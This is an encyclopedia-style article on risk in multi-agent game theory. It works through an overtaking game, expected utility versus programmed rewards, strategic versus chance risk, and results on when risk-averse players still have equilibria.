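# Risk-aware decision-making among multiple agents and the critique of risk-neutral game theory

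## Games, expected payoffs and the sources of risk

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several agents do. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a driver, a bank, a government or a computer program. When several agents act at once, each faces risk from the others, because a choice that works well against one of their actions may turn out very badly against another. Research on risk-aware decision-making among multiple agents examines how much weight an agent should give to that risk, and what happens when all agents take it into account. Some of this research criticizes the standard model, which ranks strategies by their average result. Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that this ranking gives too little weight to large but unlikely losses, and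 so leaves agents exposed to rare, dangerous actions by others.

### The overtaking game

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the actions available to each player, and a numerical payoff for each player in every possible outcome. An outcome is a combination of actions, one per player. If there are two players and each chooses once, a payoff table can show the whole game.

Slumbers and colleagues use a game in which two drivers, travelling towards each other, are each stuck behind a slow tractor. Each can stay in lane and arrive late, or overtake and arrive early. If both overtake, they meet in the middle of the road, causing a long blockage in the original game and a crash in the driving simulation the researchers based on it.

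| | B stays in lane | B overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| A stays in lane | 5, 5 | 0, 20 |
| A overtakes | 20, 0 | −50, −50 |

The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's. A picks the row and B picks the column. The drivers choose "simultaneously", which in game theory means that each commits without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms that settle their marketing plans months apart, each without knowing the other's plan.

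### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given behaviour of the others. In this game, the best response is to do the opposite of what the other driver does. If A is sure that B will stay, A overtakes, because overtaking gives 20 and staying gives 5. If A is sure that B will overtake, A stays, because staying gives 0 and overtaking gives −50.

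A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only their own. If s is a player's equilibrium strategy, t is the equilibrium strategies of everyone else, and u(s, t) is the player's expected payoff, then u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) for every other strategy s′ the player could use. This must hold for every player.

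The game has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which nobody randomises. In each, one driver overtakes and the other stays, and each driver prefers the one in which they overtake. When A overtakes and B stays, A would drop from 20 to 5 by staying and B would drop from 0 to −50 by overtaking, so neither gains by switching. The same holds with the names exchanged. The other two cells are not equilibria. If both stay, either driver could go from 5 to 20 by overtaking, and if both overtake, either could go from −50 to 0 by staying.

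A player using a mixed strategy chooses an action at random with fixed probabilities. The usual reason to do so comes from games such as matching pennies, in which two people each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, so the game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player randomizes. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

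To find the mixed equilibrium of the overtaking game, let q be the probability that B overtakes. A's expected payoff, meaning the average of A's payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is then

- for staying: 5 × (1 − q) + 0 × q = 5 − 5q
- for overtaking: 20 × (1 − q) − 50 × q = 20 − 70q

A is willing to randomise only if the two expected payoffs are equal, since otherwise A would take the better option. Setting 5 − 5q = 20 − 70q gives q = 3/13, or about 23%. The game is symmetric, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver stays with probability 10/13 and overtakes with probability 3/13. Both overtake in (3/13)², or about 5%, of encounters. Each driver's expected payoff is 50/13, roughly 3.85, which is less than the 5 each would get if both stayed in lane.

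Few drivers choose at random, and the meaning of the 3/13 has long been debated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) sets out three interpretations. In the first, players do randomise. In the second, the probabilities are shares of a large population, so 3 drivers in 13 always overtake and the other 10 never do. In the third, each driver makes a definite choice, and the probabilities describe how unsure the other driver is about it. The arithmetic is the same in all three. The third is perhaps the most natural for studying risk, because it treats the uncertainty as belonging to the person who has to act.

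The example also shows that a Nash equilibrium requires the players to have correct beliefs about each other. Suppose each driver is certain that the other will stay. The best response is to overtake, so both overtake, and each gets −50. Both drivers reasoned correctly from false beliefs, but an equilibrium by definition excludes false beliefs. Some game theorists have asked how players who choose without seeing one another's choices could come to have correct beliefs. One answer is that they get them from history or custom, as drivers do from a rule of the road.

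### What an average leaves out

Now suppose that B almost always stays in lane but overtakes 1% of the time, through impatience or a slip. A's two expected payoffs are

- for overtaking: 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × (−50) = 19.8 − 0.5 = 19.3
- for staying: 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 0 = 4.95

On this measure it is not close. The possible crash takes only half a point off the value of overtaking, and a risk-neutral player, one who ranks options by expected payoff alone, pulls out without hesitation. (Slumbers and colleagues give the same half point. Their text prints the probability as 0.01%, but the figure fits a probability of 0.01, which is 1%.)

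Overtaking gives A 20 in 99% of encounters and −50 in the other 1%, but never the average of 19.3. Staying in lane gives 5 or, rarely, 0. The standard deviation, a common measure of how far results typically fall from their average, is about 7 points for overtaking and half a point for staying. The averages, 19.3 and 4.95, don't show this difference. Very different gambles can have the same average. If the crash payoff were −5,000 instead of −50 but crashes happened only about once in 7,200 encounters, overtaking would still average 19.3.

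Over a hundred independent encounters of this kind, a driver who always overtakes collects about 1,930 points on average, compared with 495 for one who always stays, but has a 63% chance of crashing at least once. The average is a sensible guide to the long run if later gains can make up for a crash, but not if a crash ends the driver's career or life, because the remaining encounters then never take place.

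Expected payoffs do take the size of a loss into account. If the −50 in the table is changed to −5,000, the probability of overtaking in the mixed equilibrium falls from 23% to 0.3%. However, an expected payoff is an average and does not show how widely the results spread around it.

### The best guaranteed payoff

A player can also ignore probabilities and compare strategies by their worst outcomes. The security strategy, also called the maximin strategy, has the highest guaranteed payoff whatever the other players do. It is the strategy s that maximises the minimum of u(s, t) over all the others' possible strategies t. In *Maxmin Strategies*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham call this guaranteed payoff the player's "safety level".

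In the overtaking game, a driver who stays gets at least 0, while one who overtakes can get as little as −50. Mixing the two does not help, because any chance of pulling out lowers the driver's expected payoff when a car is oncoming. The security strategy is therefore to stay, and the safety level is 0.

Mixing sometimes raises a player's worst-case expected payoff. In *Individual Optimization*, a set of UC Santa Barbara lecture notes, Alice decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. With the umbrella she gets 5 if it rains and 2 if the sun shines. Without it she gets 0 in rain and 3 in sun. Always carrying it guarantees her at least 2. If she carries it with probability p, her expected payoff is 5p in rain and 3 − p in sun. The smaller of the two is largest at p = 1/2, where both equal 2.5.

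The "guaranteed" 2.5 is an average. If the coin tells Alice to leave the umbrella behind and it rains, she gets 0. Someone who wants a guaranteed minimum every day should take the umbrella, which gives at least 2. When the most cautious textbook strategy involves mixing, it protects the expected payoff, not each result.

To find a security strategy, a player needs to know only their own payoffs, not what the others want or are likely to do. This makes the strategy easy to find, but it also means the strategy ignores how likely the worst case is. A driver who follows it would stay behind the tractor even if the chance of an oncoming car pulling out were one in a billion. If both drivers follow it, they get 5 each, which is better than the mixed equilibrium but is not an equilibrium, because a driver who trusts the other to be cautious gains 15 points by overtaking. Many attitudes to risk lie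 between considering only the worst case and considering only the average, and the point at which a cautious driver stays in lane depends on which attitude is assumed.

### Payoff and utility

So far the numbers in the table have had no unit. They might be dollars, minutes saved, or the reward an engineer programmed into a self-driving car. A payoff is the number that the game assigns to an outcome, and it does not necessarily measure how much the player values that outcome. Whether it does greatly affects what an average of payoffs means.

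The weakest kind of value scale records only order. If someone prefers a to b and b to c, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that, and so do 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 (figures from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Order is enough to find the two pure equilibria of the overtaking game, but not to compute a meaningful average, because the average would depend on which numbers were chosen.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory as a mathematical subject in 1944, supplied a scale on which averages make sense. The best outcome has the value 1 and the worst has the value 0. An outcome in between has the value p if the player finds it exactly as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. For example, a driver might rank arriving early best, arriving late second and crashing worst. A driver who cared only about average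 points would accept a lottery between arriving early and crashing in place of a sure late arrival once it offered a 79% chance of arriving early. A more cautious driver might hold out for 95%, and would then value a late arrival at 0.95. These values are called utilities, and a player whose choices meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility.

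The difference between payoff and utility is easiest to see with money. For most people, an extra dollar adds less utility the more dollars they already have, which makes their utility of money concave. If a person's utility of x dollars is the square root of x, a coin toss for $100 or nothing has an expected payoff of $50 and an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5, so $25 is the certainty equivalent of the toss, the sure payoff that this person values as much as the gamble. A risk-neutral person's certainty equivalent would be $50.

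The same calculation applies to the overtaking example. If the payoffs are in dollars and A starts with $50, a crash leaves A with nothing. Overtaking then gives A a 99% chance of ending with $70 and a 1% chance of ending with $0. Under the square-root utility, this gamble is worth as much as a certain $68.61, which is a gain of $18.61, compared with an average gain of $19.30. A would still overtake, but would pay up to 69 cents to remove the risk.

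Readers of a payoff table therefore need to know which kind of number it contains. If −50 is an amount of money or a programmed reward, then 19.3 is an average of money or reward and does not yet account for the player's dislike of risk. If −50 is a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, it already accounts for that dislike.

### Chance and other players

The 1% in the example came from the other driver. If it had come from a patch of ice, the expected payoff would still be 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 50 = 19.3, but the uncertainty would be of a different kind. Hirshleifer and Riley (1992), in *Strategic uncertainty and equilibrium concepts*, separate "event uncertainty", which concerns what nature will do, from "strategic uncertainty", which concerns the actions and reactions of other people. From here on, environmental risk means uncertainty about one's own payoff due to chance events no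 player controls, and strategic risk means uncertainty about one's own payoff due to what other players may do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates both kinds of risk with a river and three bridges. The first bridge is safe. Falling rocks kill one in ten of those who cross the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. A traveller with nothing else to worry about takes the safe bridge. The danger from the rocks is an environmental risk, because it stays at 10% however long the traveller studies them.

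Suppose the traveller is now a fugitive, and an armed pursuer waits on the far bank at a bridge of her choosing. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, which gives her a reason to wait there and him a reason to avoid it, but she can follow that reasoning too. The danger she poses at each bridge has no fixed frequency because it depends on what she expects him to do. This is strategic risk. If he cares only about getting across, she cares only about stopping him, and she never misses at the bridge she guards, the equilibrium is mixed. The fugitive takes the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocky one 33% and the cobra bridge 37%, and he survives about 60% of the time. He uses the cobra bridge most because its snakes give the pursuer less reason to guard it.

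An experimenter can test whether people treat the two kinds of risk differently by keeping the possible payoffs the same and changing only their source. Chierchia, Nagel and Coricelli (2018), in *"Betting on nature" or "betting on others"*, did this with four versions of a choice between a safe amount and an uncertain, possibly larger one. Two versions were lotteries, one with known odds and one with unknown odds. The other two were games, one that rewarded players for matching each other and one that, like the overtaking game, rewarded them for choosing differently. In each version, the safe amount rose step by step, and the amount at which a participant switched to it gave their certainty equivalent.

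However, a low certainty equivalent for a game can have two causes. The participant may think the other player is likely to choose a bad action, or may dislike depending on another person, whatever the odds. A driver who stays behind the tractor might do so for either reason. *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) presents a model designed to separate the two causes, with one parameter for optimism or pessimism about the outcome and another for liking or disliking the source of the uncertainty.

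## Why standard game theory has no separate term for risk from other players

Standard game theory has no separate term for strategic risk because a player's utilities already reflect their attitude to risk, and probabilities represent their uncertainty about what the other players will do. If both are right, a separate term would be redundant. Critics reply that the payoffs used in many applications are not utilities, and that people may not treat another person's choice like the roll of a die.

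### Attitudes to risk inside the utilities

*Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) lists the four conditions that expected utility theory places on a person's preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Completeness means that the person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference when probabilities change slightly.

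The fourth condition, independence, is the main reason standard game theory has no separate term for risk. For any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above zero, it requires that a person likes A at least as much as B if and only if they like "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability p, otherwise C". Suppose a driver prefers a sure late arrival to a lottery with a 90% chance of arriving early and a 10% chance of crashing. The driver then hears that the road ahead may be closed, in which case they would have to turn back whichever option they chose. Independence requires the driver to keep the same preference, because the choice matters only if the road is open, and then it is the same choice as before.

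The first three conditions alone imply that a person chooses as if maximising some continuous function of the probabilities. Independence makes that function linear. On the scale from 0 to 1 introduced earlier, an outcome with utility u is as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability u and the worst otherwise. Independence implies that replacing every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent makes the lottery no better or worse for the person. Only the best and worst outcomes then remain, and the total probability of the best one is the sum of each original outcome's probability times its utility, which is the expected utility.

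The cautious driver from the previous section assigned a utility of 1 to arriving early, 0.95 to arriving late and 0 to crashing. If overtaking carries a 1% chance of a crash, its expected utility is 0.99 and the driver overtakes. If the chance is 6%, the expected utility is 0.94 and the driver does not overtake. A driver who cared only about average points would keep overtaking until the chance of a crash reached 21%. The 0.95 already reflects all of the cautious driver's extra caution, so subtracting a separate term for risk would count the driver's dislike of risk twice.

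Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe expected utility as the best known of many ways to get from preferences over prizes to preferences over lotteries. Crawford points out that critics have attacked its independence condition more often than the others, partly because experiments keep finding violations. In one experiment, Coombs and Huang asked people to rank two lotteries and a third that randomised between them. Independence requires the mixture to rank between the other two, but 45% of the observations did not fit. Without independence, a game may have no Nash equilibrium.

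### Other players as lotteries

Game theory then treats each action as a lottery. If B overtakes with probability q, then overtaking gives A the outcome "crash" with probability q and "arrive early" otherwise. Staying gives A a different lottery. A compares the two by expected utility, just as A would if the danger came from a patch of ice instead of B.

A lottery needs probabilities, and players in equilibrium know them because their beliefs about each other are correct. In the mixed equilibrium of the overtaking game, A knows how likely B is to take each action, but not which one B will take this time.

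In the two pure equilibria, even that uncertainty disappears. The driver who overtakes is certain that the other will stay, and is right, so neither driver faces any strategic risk. Such certainty is a strong assumption for two strangers on a country road, and it is a bigger problem for the standard defence than any of the four conditions on preferences.

### When the numbers are programmed rewards

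Risk from other players can affect an agent that maximizes expected utility. With a 1% chance that B pulls out, the driver with a square-root utility of money values overtaking at 69 cents less than its average payoff. Slumbers and colleagues object that the dominant approach in game theory assumes agents "are not affected by risk from other agents", which is false if it is a claim about expected utility.

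Many artificial agents maximise expected reward, which makes them risk-neutral in that reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward that a designer wrote. Those numbers do not come from asking the program, or its owner, to choose among lotteries. If the designer set the reward for a crash at −50, a program that maximises expected reward will overtake against a driver who pulls out 1% of the time.

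One reply is that the designer should have typed a different number. If L is the size of the crash penalty and B overtakes with probability q, then overtaking gains A 15 points over staying when B stays, and costs A an extra L points when B overtakes. A stays in lane when

L × q > 15 × (1 − q).

At q = 1%, this requires a penalty above 1,485. A driver who maximises the average payoff will then stay in lane, without any term for variance or special attitude to other drivers. Maximising an expectation can produce any degree of caution about crashes if someone chooses the payoffs to match.

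The right penalty depends on how much crash risk the designer will tolerate. A penalty of 1,485 makes the driver accept chances of a crash below 1% and refuse those above it. Lowering that threshold to one in a thousand requires a penalty of 14,985, and lowering it to one in a million requires about 15 million. A designer can calculate the penalty from an acceptable crash rate. One who just picks a round number also sets a tolerance, probably without knowing what it is. Slumbers and colleagues have a fair practical complaint that models defined only by expected utility make the level of caution hard to control.

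Re-scoring also doesn't change the pure equilibria. If A is certain that B will stay, A gains 15 points by overtaking, whether the crash penalty is 50 or 50 million. The standard test for equilibria that depend on such certainty is trembling-hand perfection. It gives each player a tremble, a small probability of taking an unintended action, and the equilibrium strategies must remain best responses. But they only have to do so as the trembles shrink towards zero. For any fixed penalty, overtaking is still the better choice if the tremble is small enough, so the equilibrium passes. A large penalty protects a driver only if the model also includes a realistic chance that the other driver will do the wrong thing.

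### A game played once

*Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games* (Yekkehkhany, Murray and Nagi, 2020) raises another objection to relying on the average payoff. By the law of large numbers, a player's average result approaches the expected payoff over many independent rounds, but someone who plays only once or a few times may get a different result.

In the smartphone market, Samsung survived the recall of the Galaxy Note 7, which cost an estimated $3 billion, and Microsoft survived leaving the phone business after buying Nokia for $7.2 billion. Companies of that size can make a series of bets that are profitable on average and absorb the failures. A company worth $500 million would have to stake most of what it owns on one attempt, and could not try again if it failed.

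This is a good argument against maximising expected money. It is much weaker against expected utility, because the four conditions concern a single choice and the derivation above does not depend on repetition. If bankruptcy rules out everything the company might have done later, bankruptcy should have a very low utility, which lowers the expected utility of entering the market.

Yekkehkhany and colleagues propose that each player, taking the others' strategies as given, choose the action most likely to yield the highest payoff in a single round, rather than the one with the highest average payoff. In symbols, the player picks the action s that maximises the probability that U(s) ≥ U(s′) for every other available action s′, where U is the random payoff. The researchers call a set of strategies in which everyone does this a risk-averse equilibrium, and they prove that every game with finitely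 many players and actions has one.

The rule does reject long shots. Suppose a project pays 1,000 with probability 5% and loses 10 otherwise, while the alternative always pays 0. The project's average payoff is 40.5, but the player turns it down because it beats the alternative only 5% of the time.

The overtaking game shows the opposite effect. Overtaking gives A a higher payoff than staying if B stays and a lower one if B overtakes, so under the rule A overtakes whenever q, the probability that B overtakes, is below 50%. The supposedly reckless driver who maximises average points overtakes only when q is below 23%. In the mixed equilibrium under the new rule, each driver overtakes half the time, and both overtake in a quarter of encounters, compared with 5% in the ordinary mixed equilibrium. Changing the crash payoff from −50 to −50 million would not affect the results under the new rule,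 because the rule depends only on which payoff is larger.

So the rule guards against gambles that usually fail, and ignores how bad a rare failure is. It does not even settle the case of the small phone company, which would enter the market with a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of ruin. (Slumbers and colleagues call this a mean-variance equilibrium, but variance plays no part in its definition.)

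### Ordinary risk and strategic risk

Re-scoring the payoffs cannot represent a player who treats a risk from another player differently from an equal risk from chance. Suppose a driver faces a 99% chance of gaining $20 and a 1% chance of losing $50, where the risk of loss comes either from ice or from another driver. Whatever utilities the driver attaches to the two sums, the expected utility is the same in both cases. No choice of utilities for money can therefore reproduce the behaviour of a driver who accepts the gamble with the ice but refuses it with the other driver.

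A defender of the standard theory can redescribe the outcomes, so that "losing $50 because of someone else" and "losing $50 because of ice" count as different outcomes with different utilities. That is sometimes reasonable, since people do mind being cheated. But if an analyst may split outcomes by how they came about whenever a choice seems to contradict the theory, the theory will fit almost any behaviour and predict very little.

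Alvin Roth drew the distinction in 1977 while studying a different kind of game. A cooperative game specifies how much each possible group of players, or coalition, can earn by working together. The Shapley value gives each player a share of the total equal to their average marginal contribution. A player's marginal contribution is the amount by which the group's earnings rise when that player joins, and it is averaged over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time.

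In his 1953 paper, Shapley suggested that the Shapley value could measure what playing a game is worth to a person. In *The expected utility of playing a game* (1988), Roth recalls being unable to explain, while teaching a first graduate course in game theory, what comparisons the value allows if it is a utility. Utilities represent somebody's preferences, and two people who rank certain outcomes identically may still rank lotteries differently, but the Shapley value is a single formula with no term for any person's preferences.

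*The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility* (Roth, 1977) showed that the Shapley value equals a person's utility of playing a game if and only if that person is neutral to both ordinary and strategic risk. Ordinary risk is the kind found in lotteries. Strategic risk, as Kargin (2005) explains Roth's term in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, is the uncertainty of the strategic interaction itself. For example, if two people have to divide a pie, the Shapley value gives each of them half. Someone neutral to both risks would be indifferent between bargaining over the pie and receiving half of it for certain. Someone averse to strategic risk might prefer a certain third to bargaining, even if they are neutral to ordinary risk.

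Roth gave no measure of how much strategic risk a game contains. Kargin proposes the standard deviation of a player's marginal contribution, and gives a three-player game in which the groups can earn these amounts:

| Group | 1 alone | 2 alone | 3 alone | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 0 | 3 | 6 | 24 | 21 | 18 | 60 |

Every player has a Shapley value of 20, but some players' contributions vary more with the order of joining. Player 1 contributes 0 when joining first and 42 when joining last, while player 3 contributes 6 when first and 36 when last. The standard deviations of the contributions are 17.2 for player 1, 15.2 for player 2 and 12.4 for player 3. A person who dislikes strategic risk would rather be player 3, but the Shapley value alone doesn't explain that preference.

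Roth's risk is narrower than the strategic risk of the overtaking game. It concerns the value of entering a negotiation, before anyone has acted, and the randomness in Kargin's measure comes from the order in which people join. But in other games too, attitudes to the two kinds of risk can vary separately, and a theory that uses one utility function for both assumes that they don't. In computer science, *Risk Control in Multi-Agent Coordination by Negotiation with a Trusted Third Party* (Wu and Soo, 1999) later made a similar distinction between moves of nature and the unpredictable behaviour of other agents. It also keeps an agent's risk preference separate from its utility function. Its agents reduce the danger by asking one another for guarantees and offering compensation through the third party. Experiments are needed to establish whether people treat the two sources of risk differently.

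### Which assumptions make players risk-neutral

The defence so far has started from individual preferences. In *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026) start instead from solution concepts, which are rules, such as Nash equilibrium, that assign a set of predicted strategies to every game. They ask which conditions on such a rule force it to treat players as risk-neutral, without assuming that anyone cares about averages.

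Their condition of distribution-monotonicity requires that players never choose a dominated action more often than the one that dominates it. One action dominates another if, given how the others play, it is at least as likely to yield more than any given amount, and more likely for some amounts. Hardly anyone would dispute that the dominating action is better, and the condition is weak, but some popular models of caution violate it. Suppose a player scores actions by their average payoff minus 0.3 times the variance, which is just enough to keep a driver in lane against a 1% chance that B pulls out. A gamble with equal chances of 0 and 20 then scores 10 − 30 = −20, so the player prefers a sure 0, even though the gamble can never yield less.

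Bracketing concerns unrelated games that are played at the same time and whose payoffs are added together, such as poker and rock-paper-scissors on the same evening. A solution concept permits bracketing if independently playing any solution of one game and any solution of the other is always a solution of the combined game. The combined game may have other solutions too, so players are free to link the games.

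Strategic invariance, which also looks harmless, requires a solution concept to make the same predictions for any two games that differ only by payments that the recipient's own action cannot affect. For example, suppose someone pays A $50 whenever B pulls out, whatever A does. When B pulls out, A now gets 50 for staying instead of 0, and 0 for overtaking instead of −50. The difference between A's two actions is still 50.

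Nash equilibrium meets this condition because the payment raises the expected payoffs of both actions equally. A risk-neutral driver overtakes only if the chance of B pulling out is below 23%, with or without the payment. For the cautious driver with $50 and a square-root utility of money, the payment raises this limit from 12% to 24%, because a crash no longer wipes out the driver's money.

Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove that the three conditions, plus the requirement that players' names don't matter, allow only players who respond to expected payoffs. For example, suppose player 1 can choose a risky action that pays 1 or −1, depending on which of two equally likely actions player 2 chooses, or a safe action that always pays 0. The averages are equal, so only an attitude to risk could favour either action. If we add 1 to both of player 1's payoffs in the case where the risky action loses,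 the risky action pays 1 or 0 and the formerly safe one pays 0 or 1. Both now give an even chance of 0 or 1, so a player who looks only at payoff distributions has no reason to prefer either. Strategic invariance implies that the player had no reason to prefer either in the original game, and so was risk-neutral there.

The example depends on player 2 choosing evenly but gives player 2 no reason to. For the proof, the researchers built a game that does. Player 1 arranges a set of face-down cards, each showing an amount of money, and player 2 picks one and pays that amount. Player 1 also decides whether to keep the money or to burn nearly all of it and collect a fixed sum. If player 2 favoured certain positions, player 1 would put the high cards there, so player 2 has to pick evenly. Player 1 then chooses between an almost certain sum and a lottery that comes entirely from player 2's behaviour.

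Bracketing extends the conclusion from these specially built games to all others. Without it, the researchers construct a solution concept that meets the remaining conditions but has a player choose the action with the lower average payoff two-thirds of the time. Bracketing rules this out because small departures from expected payoffs add up across combined games until they contradict something obvious. Suppose a player never takes 0 when 1 is on offer, but in some other game sometimes picks an action that is worse by 0.1 on average. Combine eleven copies of that game with the choice between 0 and 1. If the player brackets, they will sometimes pick the worse action in all eleven copies and take the 1. That is worse on average than picking the better action in all eleven and taking the 0, which the player never does.

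Only two kinds of prediction satisfy all the conditions. One is Nash equilibrium, or some selection from the Nash equilibria. The other is logit quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more it lowers their expected payoff. Each player chooses an action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power λ times the action's expected payoff, where λ measures how closely the player responds to payoffs. With λ = 0.1 and a 1% chance that B pulls out, A overtakes about 81% of the time.

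The theorem is probably the best argument for the standard model, because it derives risk neutrality without explicitly assuming it. A critic can most easily challenge strategic invariance, which anyone who has bought insurance has reason to doubt. Distribution-monotonicity is hard to give up, and bracketing excludes very little behaviour.

### Equilibria based on other statistics

Dropping strategic invariance while keeping the other conditions gives what Sandomirskiy and colleagues call a statistic response equilibrium. Players still reduce each action's payoff distribution to a single number, using the same method in every game, but that number need not be the average. They may choose only the actions with the highest number or, as in the logit model, choose actions with higher numbers more often.

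The conditions restrict the number to weighted averages of quantities of the form

K(a) = (1/a) × log E[e^(aX)],

where X is the random payoff, E denotes the expected value and a sets the attitude to risk. For payoffs in money, K(a) is the certainty equivalent of a person whose aversion to risk does not change with wealth. Negative values of a represent risk aversion and positive values a taste for risk. As a approaches zero, K(a) becomes the average, and at the two extremes it becomes the worst and the best possible payoff. With a 1% chance that B pulls out, driver A's two actions come out as follows.

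| Attitude to risk | Overtaking | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| average (a = 0) | 19.30 | 4.95 |
| a = −0.01 | 18.99 | 4.95 |
| a = −0.1 | −4.81 | 4.94 |
| worst case | −50 | 0 |

Somewhere between a = −0.01 and a = −0.1 the driver stops overtaking, and the crash payoff is −50 throughout.

When all the weight is on one value of a, re-scoring the payoffs would produce the same ranking of actions, but mixtures of several values can produce rankings that no re-scoring can. The researchers single out a simple family in which players combine the worst case, the average and the best case. It accounts for the Allais paradox, a well-known violation of independence. In their version, most people prefer a sure $10 to a gamble with an 89% chance of $10, a 10% chance of $11 and a 1% chance of nothing. Replacing the 89% chance of $10 with an 89% chance of nothing in both options leaves a choice between an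 11% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $11, and most people then prefer the chance of $11. No utility function for money allows both choices. A player who gives some weight to the worst case makes both, because only the gamble can leave them with nothing in the first pair, while both options can in the second.

A statistic of this kind can also separate risk from chance events from risk from other players, if the analyst averages over the chance events before writing down the payoffs. Suppose B always stays but ice causes a crash 1% of the time. Averaging over the ice gives A a payoff of 19.3 for overtaking, and a driver with a = −0.1 values overtaking at that same amount because nothing uncertain remains. If the same 1% comes from B, the driver values overtaking at −4.81. This driver is neutral to ordinary risk and averse to strategic risk, a combination that Roth's distinction allows and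 a single expected utility does not. The difference disappears if the analyst instead lists the ice as another player with fixed odds.

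## Theory: when risk-averse players still have an equilibrium

The rules at the end of the previous section score each action separately, so a player who follows one of them ignores the risk of tossing a coin between two actions. If the player instead applies a measure such as "average minus variance" to everything that might happen, including the result of the coin toss, many games have no equilibrium, pure or mixed.

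### Why Nash's proof needs concavity

In a game where players A and B each have two actions, let p be the probability that A takes A's first action, and q the probability that B takes B's first action. Each pair (p, q) is a point in a square, with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis. One set of points pairs each q with A's best p, and another pairs each p with B's best q. An equilibrium is a point in both sets.

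If A is risk-neutral, A's marks run up one side of the square until q reaches the value at which A's two actions are equally good, if there is such a value. At that q, every mixture of the two actions is equally good too, so the marks cross the square in an unbroken line and continue up the other side. A's line therefore connects the bottom of the square to the top. B's line connects the left side to the right, so the two lines must meet.

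With more players and actions, the usual tool is Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It requires that any blend of two best responses is also a best response, which means that the lines have no gaps. A continuous objective V guarantees this if it is quasi-concave in the player's own probabilities: whenever two mixed strategies both reach a certain value, every blend of them reaches it too. Concavity is a stronger condition. For any two of the player's mixed strategies x and y, and any α between 0 and 1, it requires

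V(αx + (1 − α)y) ≥ αV(x) + (1 − α)V(y).

A convex objective satisfies the reverse inequality. Expected utility satisfies both inequalities because the independence condition makes it linear in the probabilities. Crawford points out that von Neumann's original theorem on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, assumed only quasi-concavity, so the proof does not require linearity.

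### Crawford's game

Crawford also gave the standard example of what goes wrong without quasi-concavity. It is a zero-sum game, and r is a positive number.

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| A plays up | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| A plays down | 0, 0 | r, −r |

A wants to play up against left and down against right, and B wants the opposite, so there is no pure equilibrium. Set r = ½ and let both players maximise expectation minus variance. If B plays left with probability q, A's actions are worth

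- up: q − q(1 − q) = q²
- down: ½(1 − q) − ¼q(1 − q)

Up and down are equally good for A at q ≈ 0.457, where each is worth 0.209. A risk-neutral player would then be willing to toss a coin between them, but for A a fair toss is worth only 0.201. The toss adds risk because the two actions have different average payoffs, 0.457 for up and 0.271 for down. In general, if A plays up with probability p, A's objective is the weighted average of the two actions' values minus p(1 − p) times the squared difference between their average payoffs.

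A's best response therefore jumps at q = 0.457. Just below that value A always plays down, and just above it A always plays up. At the tie, either action is a best response, but a mixture of the two is not. B's best response jumps in the same way from left to right at p ≈ 0.242. Each best-response line now has a gap where the other would have crossed it. If A plays up, B plays right, so A plays down, so B plays left, and A plays up again.

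The same argument works for any r other than 1. A is willing to mix only if both actions have the same average and the same variance. If the averages differ, mixing is worse than the better action. If only the variances differ, A takes the action with the lower variance. The averages are equal when q = r/(1 + r). At that point, the variance is q(1 − q) for up and r²q(1 − q) for down, and these are equal only if r = 1. When r = 1 and B plays left half the time, both actions pay 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise. The mixed equilibrium survives because mixing doesn't change A's distribution of payoffs.

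Crawford's proof that an equilibrium can fail to exist covers players who always prefer a dominating gamble, as long as one of them strictly dislikes mixing between equally good options. The failure therefore doesn't depend on the flaw shown in the previous section, that "expectation minus variance" can rank a gamble that never loses below a sure zero.

### How often the equilibrium disappears

*When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers* (Fiat and Papadimitriou, 2010) shows that games with a mixed equilibrium are the exception when all players meet two conditions, so a counterexample need not disappear when its payoffs change slightly. The player's objective must be strictly convex in the player's own probabilities, and no two of the player's actions may ever produce the same distribution of payoffs, whatever the others do. A player who meets both conditions uses a pure strategy in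 every equilibrium. If all players meet them, mixed equilibria exist only in a set of games with measure zero, so a game whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range has a mixed equilibrium with probability zero.

Such a game either has a pure equilibrium or has no equilibrium. For large games with random payoffs, the probability of a pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, so about 37% of them have no equilibrium. The share is smaller in small random games, at one in eight for two players with two actions each.

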